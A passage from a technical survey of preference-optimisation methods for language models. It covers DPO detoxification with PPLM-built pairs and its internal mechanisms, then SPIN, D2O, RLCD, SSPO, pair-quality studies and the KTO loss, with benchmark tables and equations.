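Lee and colleagues started with the Jigsaw toxic comment dataset, which contains 561,808 online comments, each labelled toxic or non-toxic, but no harmless counterpart for any toxic comment. They trained a linear classifier, or *probe*, on GPT-2 medium's last-layer vectors for these comments, and it labelled 94% of held-out comments correctly.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most comments are non-toxic. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained a similar probe on a smaller portion of the Jigsaw data. About 90% of the comments in that portion were non-toxic, so a classifier that labelled every comment non-toxic would have been right about 90% of the time.

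The probe then served as PPLM's attribute model. The prompts were sentences from Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuation of each prompt greedily, always taking the most probable next token. PPLM generated the rejected continuation from the same prompt, using the probe to steer it towards toxicity. Plain sampling would presumably have produced few toxic continuations, because Wikipedia sentences rarely lead to abusive text.

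Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs this way and trained GPT-2 medium on them with $\beta = 0.1$. The loss on held-out pairs levelled off after about 6,000 training pairs, a quarter of the set.

Nearly all the information about toxicity in these pairs comes from the probe, and therefore from the unpaired labels on the comments. The preferred output adds little, since it is GPT-2's greedy output, which the model would most readily have written anyway. It doesn't show how to write well, and Lee and colleagues describe no check that it was harmless. It mainly serves as the second answer that the DPO loss requires.

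Because the two answers in each pair are so different, they probably cause less likelihood displacement, the fall in the preferred answer's own probability. Displacement is worst when the answers are similar, and here one is a bland encyclopaedic sentence and the other a string of insults.

Lee and colleagues tested the result on 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to draw extremely toxic continuations. They scored each continuation with Perspective API, so their figures are not comparable with maximum toxicity, which keeps only the worst of 25 continuations. Perplexity here measures how well the model still predicts Wikipedia text. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences and the real continuations.

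Lee and colleagues compared DPO with a cruder method that needs no pairs, which subtracts a direction associated with toxicity from the model's last-layer state at each token. The three directions they used were the probe's weight vector, a single vector among GPT-2's weights that promotes swear words, and the main component of 128 such vectors. They chose how much to subtract so that perplexity was close to the DPO model's.

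| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.193 |
| Single toxic vector subtracted | 0.305 | 23.30 | 0.192 |
| Main component of 128 toxic vectors subtracted | 0.268 | 23.48 | 0.193 |
| Probe vector subtracted | 0.245 | 23.56 | 0.193 |
| DPO on PPLM pairs | 0.208 | 23.34 | 0.195 |

DPO more than halved toxicity and only slightly increased perplexity. It reduced toxicity more than subtracting any of the vectors did, but subtracting the probe vector achieved 85% of DPO's reduction without PPLM, pairs or changes to the model's weights.

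Both quality measures use Wikipedia text, as did the training prompts, so they could have failed to detect damage to other kinds of writing.

### What a model can learn from these pairs

The two halves of a pair differ in how they were generated as well as in toxicity. GPT-2 generated one half greedily, while PPLM generated the other by sampling among the ten most probable tokens with shifted activations. DPO raises the probability of the non-toxic half relative to the toxic one, using any difference between them. If PPLM leaves recognisable traces in its text, a model can lower its loss by making those traces less likely, without learning anything about toxicity.

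Steering text with PPLM can make it less fluent. Dathathri and colleagues asked annotators to rate the fluency of text that PPLM had steered towards positive or negative sentiment, on a scale from 1 to 5. Without selection among several samples, steering lowered the average rating from 3.54 to 2.79. Perplexity barely changed (42.1 before, 41.8 after), so a filter based on perplexity would have missed the drop in fluency. A simpler version of PPLM, which promotes words from a list, failed more visibly. With a list of science words and a large step size, a passage about potatoes degenerated into repetitions of the word "experiment".

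Lee and colleagues used much stronger settings than Dathathri and colleagues had used for detoxification. They list a step size of 0.4 and 50 iterations, compared with a step size of 0.02 and ten updates per token. If an iteration is one update, as it is for Madotto and colleagues, PPLM could push the stored activations up to 100 times as far at each token.

Madotto and colleagues found that PPLM's text loses fluency when the step size and number of iterations are both high. A KL weight of 0.1, ten times the usual value, would have offset some of this loss, but fusion can't have helped much with $\lambda$ at 0.95. The rejected halves of the pairs therefore probably contain a good deal of broken text as well as toxic text.

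Models trained on PPLM's output can pick up its patterns. Madotto and colleagues' adapters matched the intended style or topic more often than PPLM itself (70% of the time against 50%, by a separate classifier), but their replies used a less varied vocabulary. The negative ones relied heavily on "horrible", "terrible" and "worst". DPO instead trains a model away from PPLM's toxic output, so Lee and colleagues' model may have learned to avoid a narrow set of words more than hostility in general. The tokens closest to the probe they used to steer PPLM are nearly all obscenities.

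Even without PPLM's traces, the two texts in a pair would differ in more than toxicity. In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) took matched toxic and non-toxic texts, subtracted GPT-2's internal representation of one from that of the other, and broke the differences down into their main components. The largest component represented punctuation and very common words. After they removed it, the next two represented swear words and insults, and the two after that represented general topics such as politics. They argue that a DPO step mixes these components, and they propose an edit to the weights that removes only the toxic part.

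Still, artefacts can't be the whole explanation, because toxicity fell in the test even though GPT-2 wrote the continuations without PPLM. A model that had learned only to avoid PPLM's artefacts should have stayed about as toxic as before.

Li and colleagues add stronger evidence. They trained six multilingual models on the same 24,576 English pairs and tested them in 17 languages, with 25 continuations per prompt. The table's last column measures variety as the share of distinct words in the continuations.

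| Model | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% → 3.9% | 18.74 → 23.68 | 0.520 → 0.487 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% → 6.3% | 18.56 → 25.38 | 0.518 → 0.522 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% → 14.5% | 19.07 → 21.59 | 0.513 → 0.520 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% → 21.4% | 14.31 → 17.01 | 0.569 → 0.530 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% → 20.1% | 16.27 → 19.93 | 0.527 → 0.475 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% → 23.2% | 15.84 → 18.32 | 0.509 → 0.428 |

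Quirks of English GPT-2 text seem unlikely to have made Korean or Arabic output less toxic. The pattern across languages also suggests that the models learned something about meaning. In mGPT, toxicity fell most in the languages whose sentences the model represents most like their English translations (a correlation of 0.73). The effect was weaker in the larger models, probably because Li and colleagues updated less than 2% of those models' parameters.

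As side effects, perplexity rose in all six models and word variety fell in four. Greedy text tends to be repetitive, so we would expect variety to fall if the models had partly copied the decoding style of the preferred half of each pair. But variety didn't fall in the two BLOOM models, and Li and colleagues point out that preference training reduces it in other tasks too. It seems reasonable to suspect some copying of style, but these figures can't establish it.

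A better test would hold the decoding method constant. PPLM could generate both halves of each pair with the same step size and number of updates, steering one towards toxicity and the other away from it. If toxicity then fell as far as before, the artefacts contributed little. An equally informative placebo test would pair greedy text with PPLM text steered towards something harmless, such as sport, and check whether toxicity still falls. Lee and colleagues report neither experiment, and Li and colleagues reused the pairs unchanged, so neither study shows how much of the effect comes from the artefacts.

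### What changes inside the model

Lee and colleagues built the pairs in order to see what DPO does to a model's internals. They looked mainly at the neurons in the *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a component of every layer. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 of these neurons in each of its 24 layers. Each neuron has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, which are fixed weights and unrelated to the stored keys and values that PPLM alters. The layer's output is

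$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \phi(h \cdot k_i)$$

where $h$ is the model's current internal state and $\phi$ a fixed non-linear function. The key determines how strongly the neuron responds to the state, which is its activation $m_i$. The value is what the neuron then adds to the state, and it makes some tokens more likely and others less. The "toxic vectors" in the subtraction experiments are value vectors that point in nearly the same direction as the probe. Many of them promote swear words or insults.

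DPO barely changed these vectors. Every parameter in the model kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means an identical direction. The toxic neurons were less active because DPO had shifted the model's internal state so that it matched their keys less closely.

The shift came from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of those changes pointed in the opposite direction to the shift, because $\phi$ gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative activation, and multiplying a vector by a negative number reverses it. Most neurons are inactive at any given moment, so the reversed changes add up.

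Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the changes small. A simpler explanation is that the learning rate was one millionth and 6,000 pairs in batches of four make only 1,500 updates, so no weight could have moved far under any loss. Whatever the cause, the toxic vectors remain in the model, and someone with access to its weights can restore the suppressed behaviour.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, agree that DPO makes small changes everywhere but dispute that reduced activation of toxic neurons explains the drop in toxicity. They trained four models on Lee and colleagues' pairs and then used *activation patching*, in which they took each model from before DPO, set chosen neurons to their average activation after DPO, and changed nothing else. If those neurons explain the effect, toxicity should fall about as much as it did under DPO.

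They patched the 256 neurons whose value vectors were most similar to the probe. Separately, they patched every neuron that pushed less towards toxicity after DPO than before. The scores come from Detoxify, a different classifier, so the GPT-2 figures differ from the earlier ones.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | All toxicity-reducing neurons patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
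| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, and about 3% in Llama and Gemma. The Mistral figure follows from a score of 0.191 after DPO, although an appendix gives that score as 0.221. Lee and colleagues' explanation holds best for GPT-2, the one model they studied, but even there it leaves about three quarters of the effect unexplained.

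The rest of the reduction is spread across many neurons, each contributing very little. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of MLP neurons pushed less towards toxicity and the others pushed more, so their changes partly cancelled. That is probably why patching only the neurons that pushed less reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, though it also lowered F1, from 0.193 to 0.170 in GPT-2.

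Yang and colleagues sort the helpful neurons into four groups, according to whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before training. DPO lowers activations when the vector points towards toxicity and raises them when it points away. The four groups follow from the way the neurons are sorted, because two yes-or-no properties always give four combinations. The patching result shows that the effect is spread over more than half of the MLP neurons, but not that DPO uses four distinct mechanisms.

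A few neurons can be enough to control toxicity without being the main way DPO reduces it. Li and colleagues found 36 toxic neurons among mGPT's 196,608, and reducing the activations of just those 36 cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues' result, but Li and colleagues chose how far to reduce the activations, whereas Yang and colleagues set each neuron only to the level that DPO had produced.

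These internal measurements don't settle the question about artefacts either. Yang and colleagues found practically no correlation between how much DPO changed a neuron's activation and how closely the neuron aligned with the toxicity probe (at most 0.004 in any model). They describe the changes as largely random and suspect a by-product of regularisation. But a model that had also learned to avoid PPLM's broken text would show many changes unrelated to toxicity too. Repeating the analysis on pairs with matched decoding would help to separate the effects of regularisation from those of PPLM's artefacts.

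Yang and colleagues also reproduced DPO's effect without any pairs. They shifted the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, each in the direction that the probe associates with less toxicity. Toxicity was the same as with DPO in Llama and lower in the other three models. F1 was worse than with DPO in all four models, at 0.196 in Llama compared with 0.221. On this evidence, labelled comments and a probe are enough to suppress toxicity, but training on the generated pairs does less harm to the model's other writing. That advantage may come partly from tuning, because Yang and colleagues added a separate KL penalty to DPO and set its strength for each model to preserve perplexity and F1.

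## Other ways to supply the missing answer

PPLM made pairs from labelled comments, using a classifier to steer the toxic half of each pair. A trainer may instead have only good answers, only bad ones, only prompts, or a few pairs and a lot of unlabelled text. All four can be turned into pairs, usually by sampling from a language model, and the problems that result depend mostly on which half of the pair the trainer already had.

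### Good answers only

Suppose the shop has only a file of well-written replies to customers. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which treats each of these replies as the preferred answer and samples the rejected one from the model itself, without checking that it is worse.

Training runs in rounds. In each round, the model from the round before, $\pi_t$, writes the rejected answers $y'$ and also serves as the reference model:

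$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPIN}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the DPO loss with a reference model that changes every round. If training reached the exact minimum, the next model would be

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

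where $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution that the example answers come from. With $\lambda = 1$, one round would reproduce $p_{\mathrm{data}}$, which is also the target of SFT. A larger $\lambda$ gives smaller steps.

At the start of a round, the update is on average an SFT step on the examples. All pairs have equal weight at that point, and the rejected answers are the model's own samples. The gradient of their log-probability averages to zero because probabilities must add up to one, so only the examples contribute. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove that the gradient is close to that of SFT plus a KL penalty when $\beta$ is small and training keeps drawing fresh rejected answers from the current model. In their test on UltraFeedback prompts, this kind of DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 37.6, and plain SFT on the same preferred answers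 raised it to 35.8.

As the model approaches the examples, the average training step shrinks to zero. Once the two distributions match, both answers in a pair are draws from the same source, so the preference label is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues prove that the current model is then a minimum of the loss, so training should stop there. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) are more critical of this end point. They consider the case where the model writes the example word for word. The margin is then zero under any policy, so the loss is always $\log 2$ and every policy is optimal. This is compatible with the proof, because matching distributions still produce different answers, and moving away from the current model then raises the average loss. On a finite dataset, though, the arbitrary labels are noise that the model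 can fit.

Self-play can produce identical pairs early. In *FormulaSPIN* (2026), which applies self-play to spreadsheet formulas, 71.4% of the formulas sampled before the first round matched the reference exactly. Another 12.5% were written differently but gave the right result, so a pair that rejects one of them trains the model away from a correct formula. Accuracy on an out-of-domain test rose from 63.4% to 69.1% over the first four iterations, then stayed at about 69%.

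Chen and colleagues started from a 7B model already trained with SFT on UltraChat, a dialogue dataset, and reused 50,000 prompts from that dataset. Four rounds of SPIN raised the model's average over six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and later gains approached zero. More SFT on UltraChat added less than a point. This difference seems to conflict with the near-equivalence to SFT, but the model had already trained on these examples, and SPIN keeps its rejected answers fixed within a round, so their effects stop cancelling out once the policy changes.

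SPIN did less well in a later test by Wang, Sun and colleagues, which used the same starting model and ten benchmarks. Its average rose from 38.56 to a peak of 41.14 in the third round, then fell to 40.62 by the fifth. SFT on all 200,000 examples reached 42.01. Their variant drops the reference model and adds a comparison between the current model's answer and one from the initial model. This comparison doesn't vanish as training proceeds. The variant reached 43.47, or 41.79 without the added comparison. SPACE instead classifies each answer separately as real or generated. When the two answers are identical, its loss is lowest at a log-ratio of zero, so it holds the policy in place much as PRO's regulariser does.

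Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the examples still limits how well the model can perform. They describe this limit as human-level performance, but an OpenAI model generated the UltraChat dialogues.

### Bad answers only

With only a file of replies that drew complaints, the trainer needs a preferred half. Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O), from Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, samples $K$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_K$ from the model and contrasts their average with the bad answer $y_l$:

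$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{D2O}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\bar{u} - \alpha\, u^+(y_l)\Big)\Big], \qquad \bar{u} = \frac{u^-(y_1) + \dots + u^-(y_K)}{K}$$

Here $u^-$ and $u^+$ are log-ratios against two different reference models:

$$u^-(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{r^-}(y \mid x)}, \qquad u^+(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{r^+}(y \mid x)}$$

In principle $\pi_{r^-}$ is a more harmful reference model and $\pi_{r^+}$ a more helpful one, but the experiments used the original model for both, with $K = 11$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$. Averaging over the samples dilutes the effect of any harmful one, and the samples help the policy keep producing ordinary text while the bad answers lose probability.

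Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, on about 14,000 prompts from a human-labelled safety dataset. Reward models scored the outputs, and GPT-4 judged how often each trained model beat the original.

| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Wins against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca) | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| DPO, human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.43% |
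| DPO, generated good and human-labelled bad answers | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.40% |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.82% |
| D2O without moral instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.81% |
| D2O without generated answers | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.32% |

Nearly all of D2O's reduction in harmfulness depended on instructions that Duan and colleagues added to the prompt when sampling the preferred answers, some of which told the model to behave morally. Without these instructions (fifth row), D2O kept only about 5% of the reduction and did worse on that measure than with no generated answers at all, a setting close to NPO. Alpaca's unguided answers to harmful requests are often harmful, and the loss favours them.

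On the same generated data, D2O reduced harmfulness more than DPO did, but it also reduced helpfulness, which DPO left almost unchanged.

### Prompts only

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) uses prompts to generate both answers in a pair, one intended to be better and one worse, so it needs no existing answers. For each conversation, it prompts a model for one reply described as harmless, for example, and another described as harmful, then labels the first as preferred without checking either reply.

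The two prompts should have nearly identical wording so that the replies differ in little besides the intended attribute. PPLM's artefacts raise the same concern about unintended differences, but here at least the same procedure generates both replies. The remaining risk is a wrong label, since a model may ignore or misunderstand the instruction.

Yang, Klein and colleagues used the pairs to train a preference model and then ran PPO, though the pairs would also suit DPO. They compared RLCD with the more common practice of sampling two replies to one prompt and having a language model score them. Human raters' average scores for the two methods add up to nine, so 4.5 is a tie. When a 7B model made the data, RLCD scored 5.62 to 3.38 on harmlessness and 5.88 to 3.12 on helpfulness. With a 30B model, it scored 4.71 to 4.29 on harmlessness and 4.51 to 4.49 on helpfulness. A plausible reason for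 the narrower gap is that the larger model could tell two similar replies apart, so the contrasting prompts helped less.

If a reward model is available, a trainer can also sample several answers to each prompt, score them, and pair the best with the worst. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, raised the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200 and found that the trained models did not improve and in some cases got worse.

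To find out why, they picked seven points on each prompt's reward distribution (the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations above and below the mean) and trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings. The most reliable pairing was an answer two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below it. Trained on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 48.18% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, about three points more than with the usual recipe. Pairing the highest-reward answer with the lowest gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which suggests that the worst of 200 samples is too easy to tell apart from the best.

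The practical recipe uses the best of all the samples as the chosen answer and the worst of a random five as the rejected one. The rejected answer is meant to approximate a reward two standard deviations below the mean, but if rewards are normally distributed, the worst of five averages only 1.2 standard deviations below. Results still improved with more samples, up to a point, so the exact position of the rejected answer may matter less than avoiding the extreme.

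### A few pairs and many unlabelled outputs

*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) introduces semi-supervised preference optimisation (SSPO), which starts with a small set of real pairs and a large set of unlabelled single answers. Without generating new text, SSPO compares each single answer with a hypothetical rival whose reward equals a threshold $\delta$. It labels the answer good if its reward is higher than $\delta$ and bad if it is lower.

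The reward is $\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the log-probability per token, with no reference model. A theorem states when a suitable threshold exists. Suppose the rewards of $n$ losing answers have mean $\mu_l$, those of $n$ winning answers have a higher mean $\mu_w$, and both distributions have tails no heavier than normal curves with spreads $\sigma_l$ and $\sigma_w$. If some $t_1$ and $t_2$ satisfy

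$$n\left(e^{-t_1^2/2\sigma_l^2} + e^{-t_2^2/2\sigma_w^2}\right) \le \alpha, \qquad \delta^* = \mu_l + t_1 = \mu_w - t_2$$

then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ every losing answer falls below $\delta^*$ and every winning one above it.

The second condition is demanding, although Lee, Lim and colleagues call the assumptions mild. With 611 pairs, equal spreads and $\alpha = 0.05$, $t_1$ and $t_2$ must each be about 4.5 standard deviations, so the two means must be nine standard deviations apart. With 6,113 pairs, they must be ten apart. In practice rewards overlap, as the paper's plots of early training show, so the theorem is better read as describing the ideal case.

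The working method estimates the two reward distributions from the real pairs, using a smoothed histogram, and picks the threshold that minimises the expected share of wrong labels. If the distributions were normal with means one standard deviation apart, even the best threshold would mislabel 31% of answers.

Another problem is that SSPO applies one threshold to all prompts, although comparisons don't set a common zero point across prompts. Log-probability per token is high for any predictable answer, so a dull reply to an easy question may pass the threshold while a good reply to an unusual question falls below it.

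A curriculum limits the damage from early mistakes. The total loss is $\gamma' R_{\text{pairs}} + (1-\gamma') R_{\text{unpaired}}$, where the weight $\gamma'$ starts near 1 and decays exponentially to the share of real pairs in the data. With 611 pairs and 20,786 single answers, that share is under 3%, so by the end the model trains almost entirely on labels it assigned itself.

The main experiments used pairs from UltraFeedback and single answers from UltraChat. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with 1% or 10% of the pairs. SSRM and SPA are earlier methods that also extend a small set of preferences with machine-made labels.

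| Method | Mistral-7B, 1% | Mistral-7B, 10% | Llama-3-8B, 1% | Llama-3-8B, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.0 | 18.0 | 12.1 | 13.0 |
| KTO | 16.4 | 18.8 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| SSRM | 14.9 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| SPA | 18.2 | 19.1 | 13.4 | 14.5 |
| SSPO | 26.7 | 30.0 | 14.8 | 20.7 |

On Mistral, SSPO trained on 611 pairs beat every rival trained on ten times as many. On Llama 3 with 1% of the pairs, it matched SSRM. The curriculum contributed little, since Mistral still scored 26.0 and 29.3 with a fixed weight of 0.5. DPO and KTO were trained only on the pairs, and no control simply marked every UltraChat answer as good, so it's hard to tell how much the threshold adds beyond the extra text.

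A toy experiment raises the same doubt. Lee, Lim and colleagues used SSPO to train GPT-2 to prefer short words to long ones, and it reached 84.1% accuracy from ten pairs. When they swapped half the labels, which left the pairs with no information on balance, it still reached 75.7%, so some of that accuracy must come from something other than the preferences.

### Which constructed pairs work best

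Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the preferred answer matters most. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with no post-training beyond supervised fine-tuning, on pairs of answers that a reward model had scored for quality. Better preferred answers raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the quality gap between the two answers stayed roughly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the preferred answers stayed the same.

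Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same starting model in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They paired seven Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes in all 21 possible ways and marked the larger model's answer as preferred. Performance rose with the average quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Training on a 3B model's answers as preferred over a 1.5B model's raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The official Tülu 3 preference data, which used much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o labelling, gave 63.0.

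The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Geng and colleagues also found that the quality of the preferred answers matters when it is well below the trained model's own level. When a 1.5B model wrote those answers, the average score reached only 59.3. Pan and colleagues' weaker answers may have been in that range. Pan and colleagues also put most weight on AlpacaEval 2. In Geng and colleagues' results too, AlpacaEval 2 scores varied far more than the average, from 15.8 to 36.1 across the three small-model datasets.

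Very small gaps between the two answers gave poor results in most of these experiments. Xiao and colleagues' Llama model won only 34.63% of comparisons when the answers were one standard deviation apart at the top of the range. In Geng and colleagues' tests, preferring a 72B model's answers to those of a 32B or 14B model made the 8B model being trained worse than before. Training lowered the probability of both answers in those pairs. Since both were much better than the 8B model could write, likelihood displacement was probably making good behaviour less likely.

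It is less clear whether the answers should come from the model being trained. Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of their data with pairs whose rejected answers came from the current model. AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.5 to 39.4 when the preferred answers were good and from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor, but TruthfulQA fell from 58.6 to 56.7 in the first case. Yet Geng and colleagues got strong results without any answers from the trained model. *InCo-DPO* (2025) tested the arrangement closest to SPIN, in which an outside model's answer is always preferred and the trained model's own is always rejected. This arrangement did worse than pairs drawn entirely from the trained model. The paper attributes this to prompts on which the model's own answer was better, but that can't be the full explanation, because it had already filtered out pairs where the outside answer scored lower.

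If the rejected answers come from the current policy, their effect on training cancels out on average, so training helps only if the preferred answers are better than what the model already writes. If the rejected answers come from a weaker model, the model can learn from the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers from older, weaker models. SFT on the preferred answers lowered its benchmark average from 63.9 to 56.1, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

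The evidence for minimally edited pairs, where one answer is a small alteration of the other, is indirect. *DCRM* (2025) classifies common preference datasets by whether the two answers share a source and by who or what labels them, and the comparisons above vary the same factors. Editing would remove unrelated differences between the answers, as RLCD's matched prompts try to do. But similar answers are also the most prone to displacement, and a model can over-learn a narrow, consistent difference. When Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer answers with three bold headings to answers with two, its average rose from about 6 headings per answer to 81, with nearly every word made a heading.

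### Whose judgement a generated pair carries

A constructed pair still contains a judgement, which comes from whatever wrote or scored the answers. In SPIN, it is the assumption that the examples are better than the model's own answers. In RLCD, it is how the model interprets "harmful", and in best-and-worst sampling it is the reward model's scores. Geng and colleagues' rule that the larger model wins agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs. That is good for a rule that needs no scoring of the answers, but about one pair in five still has a preference that GPT-4o would not have given.

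Lee, Lim and colleagues warn that synthetic preferences pass on the biases of the model that generates them. SSPO reduces this risk by starting from existing preference data, but any bias in those 611 pairs can spread to 20,786 further labels. Automatic evaluation may miss this bias because the judge is often similar to the labeller. For example, GPT-4 scored the UltraFeedback answers, and GPT-4 Turbo decides the winners on AlpacaEval 2. None of these methods can add facts that their sources lack, such as the shop's refund policy.

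## Learning from separate good and bad labels

A trainer can also do without the missing half of the pair. In DPO, the rejected answer gives the policy something to avoid and sets a baseline that the preferred answer has to beat. If that baseline can come from somewhere else, one labelled output is enough to compute a loss.

Ethayarajh and colleagues reach this idea by treating the rejected answer as a baseline. On their reading, DPO measures how far the preferred answer's implicit reward exceeds the baseline, which could also come from something other than a single rejected answer. They also had evidence that crude labels might be enough. An offline variant of PPO, given a reward of +1 for each preferred answer and −1 for each rejected one, matched DPO on six of seven models. They looked for a better loss because this variant fell behind DPO on the largest model, with 30 billion parameters,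 and was hard to tune.

### From gambles to a loss

Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), takes its shape from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain how people choose between gambles. According to the theory, people judge an outcome $z$ by its distance $d = z - z_0$ from a reference point $z_0$, such as what they already have:

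$$v = d^{\,\alpha} \;\text{ for a gain } (d \ge 0), \qquad v = -\lambda\,|d|^{\,\alpha} \;\text{ for a loss } (d < 0)$$

In experiments with monetary gambles, the median estimates were $\alpha = 0.88$ and $\lambda = 2.25$. A gain of \$100 then has a value of about 58 and a loss of \$100 a value of about −129, so a gain of roughly \$250 makes up for a loss of \$100. Because $\alpha$ is below 1, doubling a gain less than doubles its value.

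KTO changes this theory in three ways. First, it drops the part about probabilities, which says that people overrate rare events, because someone who reads one answer doesn't see the model's whole distribution of answers. This is reasonable, but the dropped part can have a large effect. Someone offered an 80% chance of \$100 might settle for a sure \$60, although the gamble is worth \$80 on average. Under the value function alone, the gamble would be worth about \$78 to them, so nearly all the caution in this case comes from the part that KTO leaves out.

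Ethayarajh and colleagues also replace Kahneman and Tversky's value function with the logistic function $\sigma$, because the exponent $\alpha$ makes training numerically unstable. Both functions are S-shaped, steepest at the reference point and flatter on both sides, but the logistic function levels off completely, whereas Kahneman and Tversky's keeps growing. The number $\beta$ sets how soon the logistic function levels off.

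Finally, two weights replace $\lambda$: $\lambda_D$ for desirable outputs and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable ones. With $u(x,y)$ for the log-ratio of an output, the loss for one labelled output is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(u(x,y) - z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if the label is good} \\ \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - u(x,y))\big)\big] & \text{if the label is bad} \end{cases}$$

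Suppose training has made the shop's apology about 150 times as likely as it is under the reference model, which is a log-ratio of 5. Let $\beta = 0.1$, $z_0 = 2$ and both weights equal 1. Then $\beta(5 - 2) = 0.3$ and $\sigma(0.3) = 0.574$. If the worker clicked thumbs-up, the loss is $1 - 0.574 = 0.426$. If the worker clicked thumbs-down, it is 0.574.

The two labels push the log-probability in opposite directions with gradients of equal size, $\lambda\beta\,\sigma(0.3)\,\sigma(-0.3) \approx 0.024$. The maximum is 0.025, for an output at the reference point. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gradient halves only when the log-ratio is about 18 away from $z_0$, so the curve is nearly straight over a wide range.

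The shape of the loss still matters a lot in practice. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B derivative on UltraFeedback with several versions of the loss and tested the resulting models on GSM8K (school mathematics) and BBH (hard reasoning tasks).

| Version of the loss | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| $z_0$ fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
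| $-\log\sigma$ instead of $1-\sigma$ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Straight line instead of an S-curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |

The collapse in the last row is unsurprising because, with a linear function, each label keeps pushing at full strength however far the output has already moved. Guo and colleagues split the DPO loss into an optimiser and a regulariser, and the linear function has only the optimiser, so nothing stops the push.

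In practice, the method keeps little of prospect theory. Both weights are 1 by default, so there is no loss aversion. The weights also depend on the label rather than on which side of the reference point an output falls, so a good output below $z_0$ still gets the weight meant for gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues think people almost certainly judge text differently from monetary gambles. Prospect theory inspired the design, but the evidence for using it comes from experiments like those in the table.

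### What the reference point does

In KTO, $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, so the loss compares a labelled output's log-ratio with the average log-ratio of outputs sampled from the policy.

Computing it properly would mean sampling from the policy at every step, which is slow. KTO reuses the labelled outputs instead. Within a small batch, it matches each prompt with the next example's output, so that the late-parcel complaint might be followed by a recipe for soup. It then averages the log-ratios of these mismatched combinations and replaces a negative average with zero:

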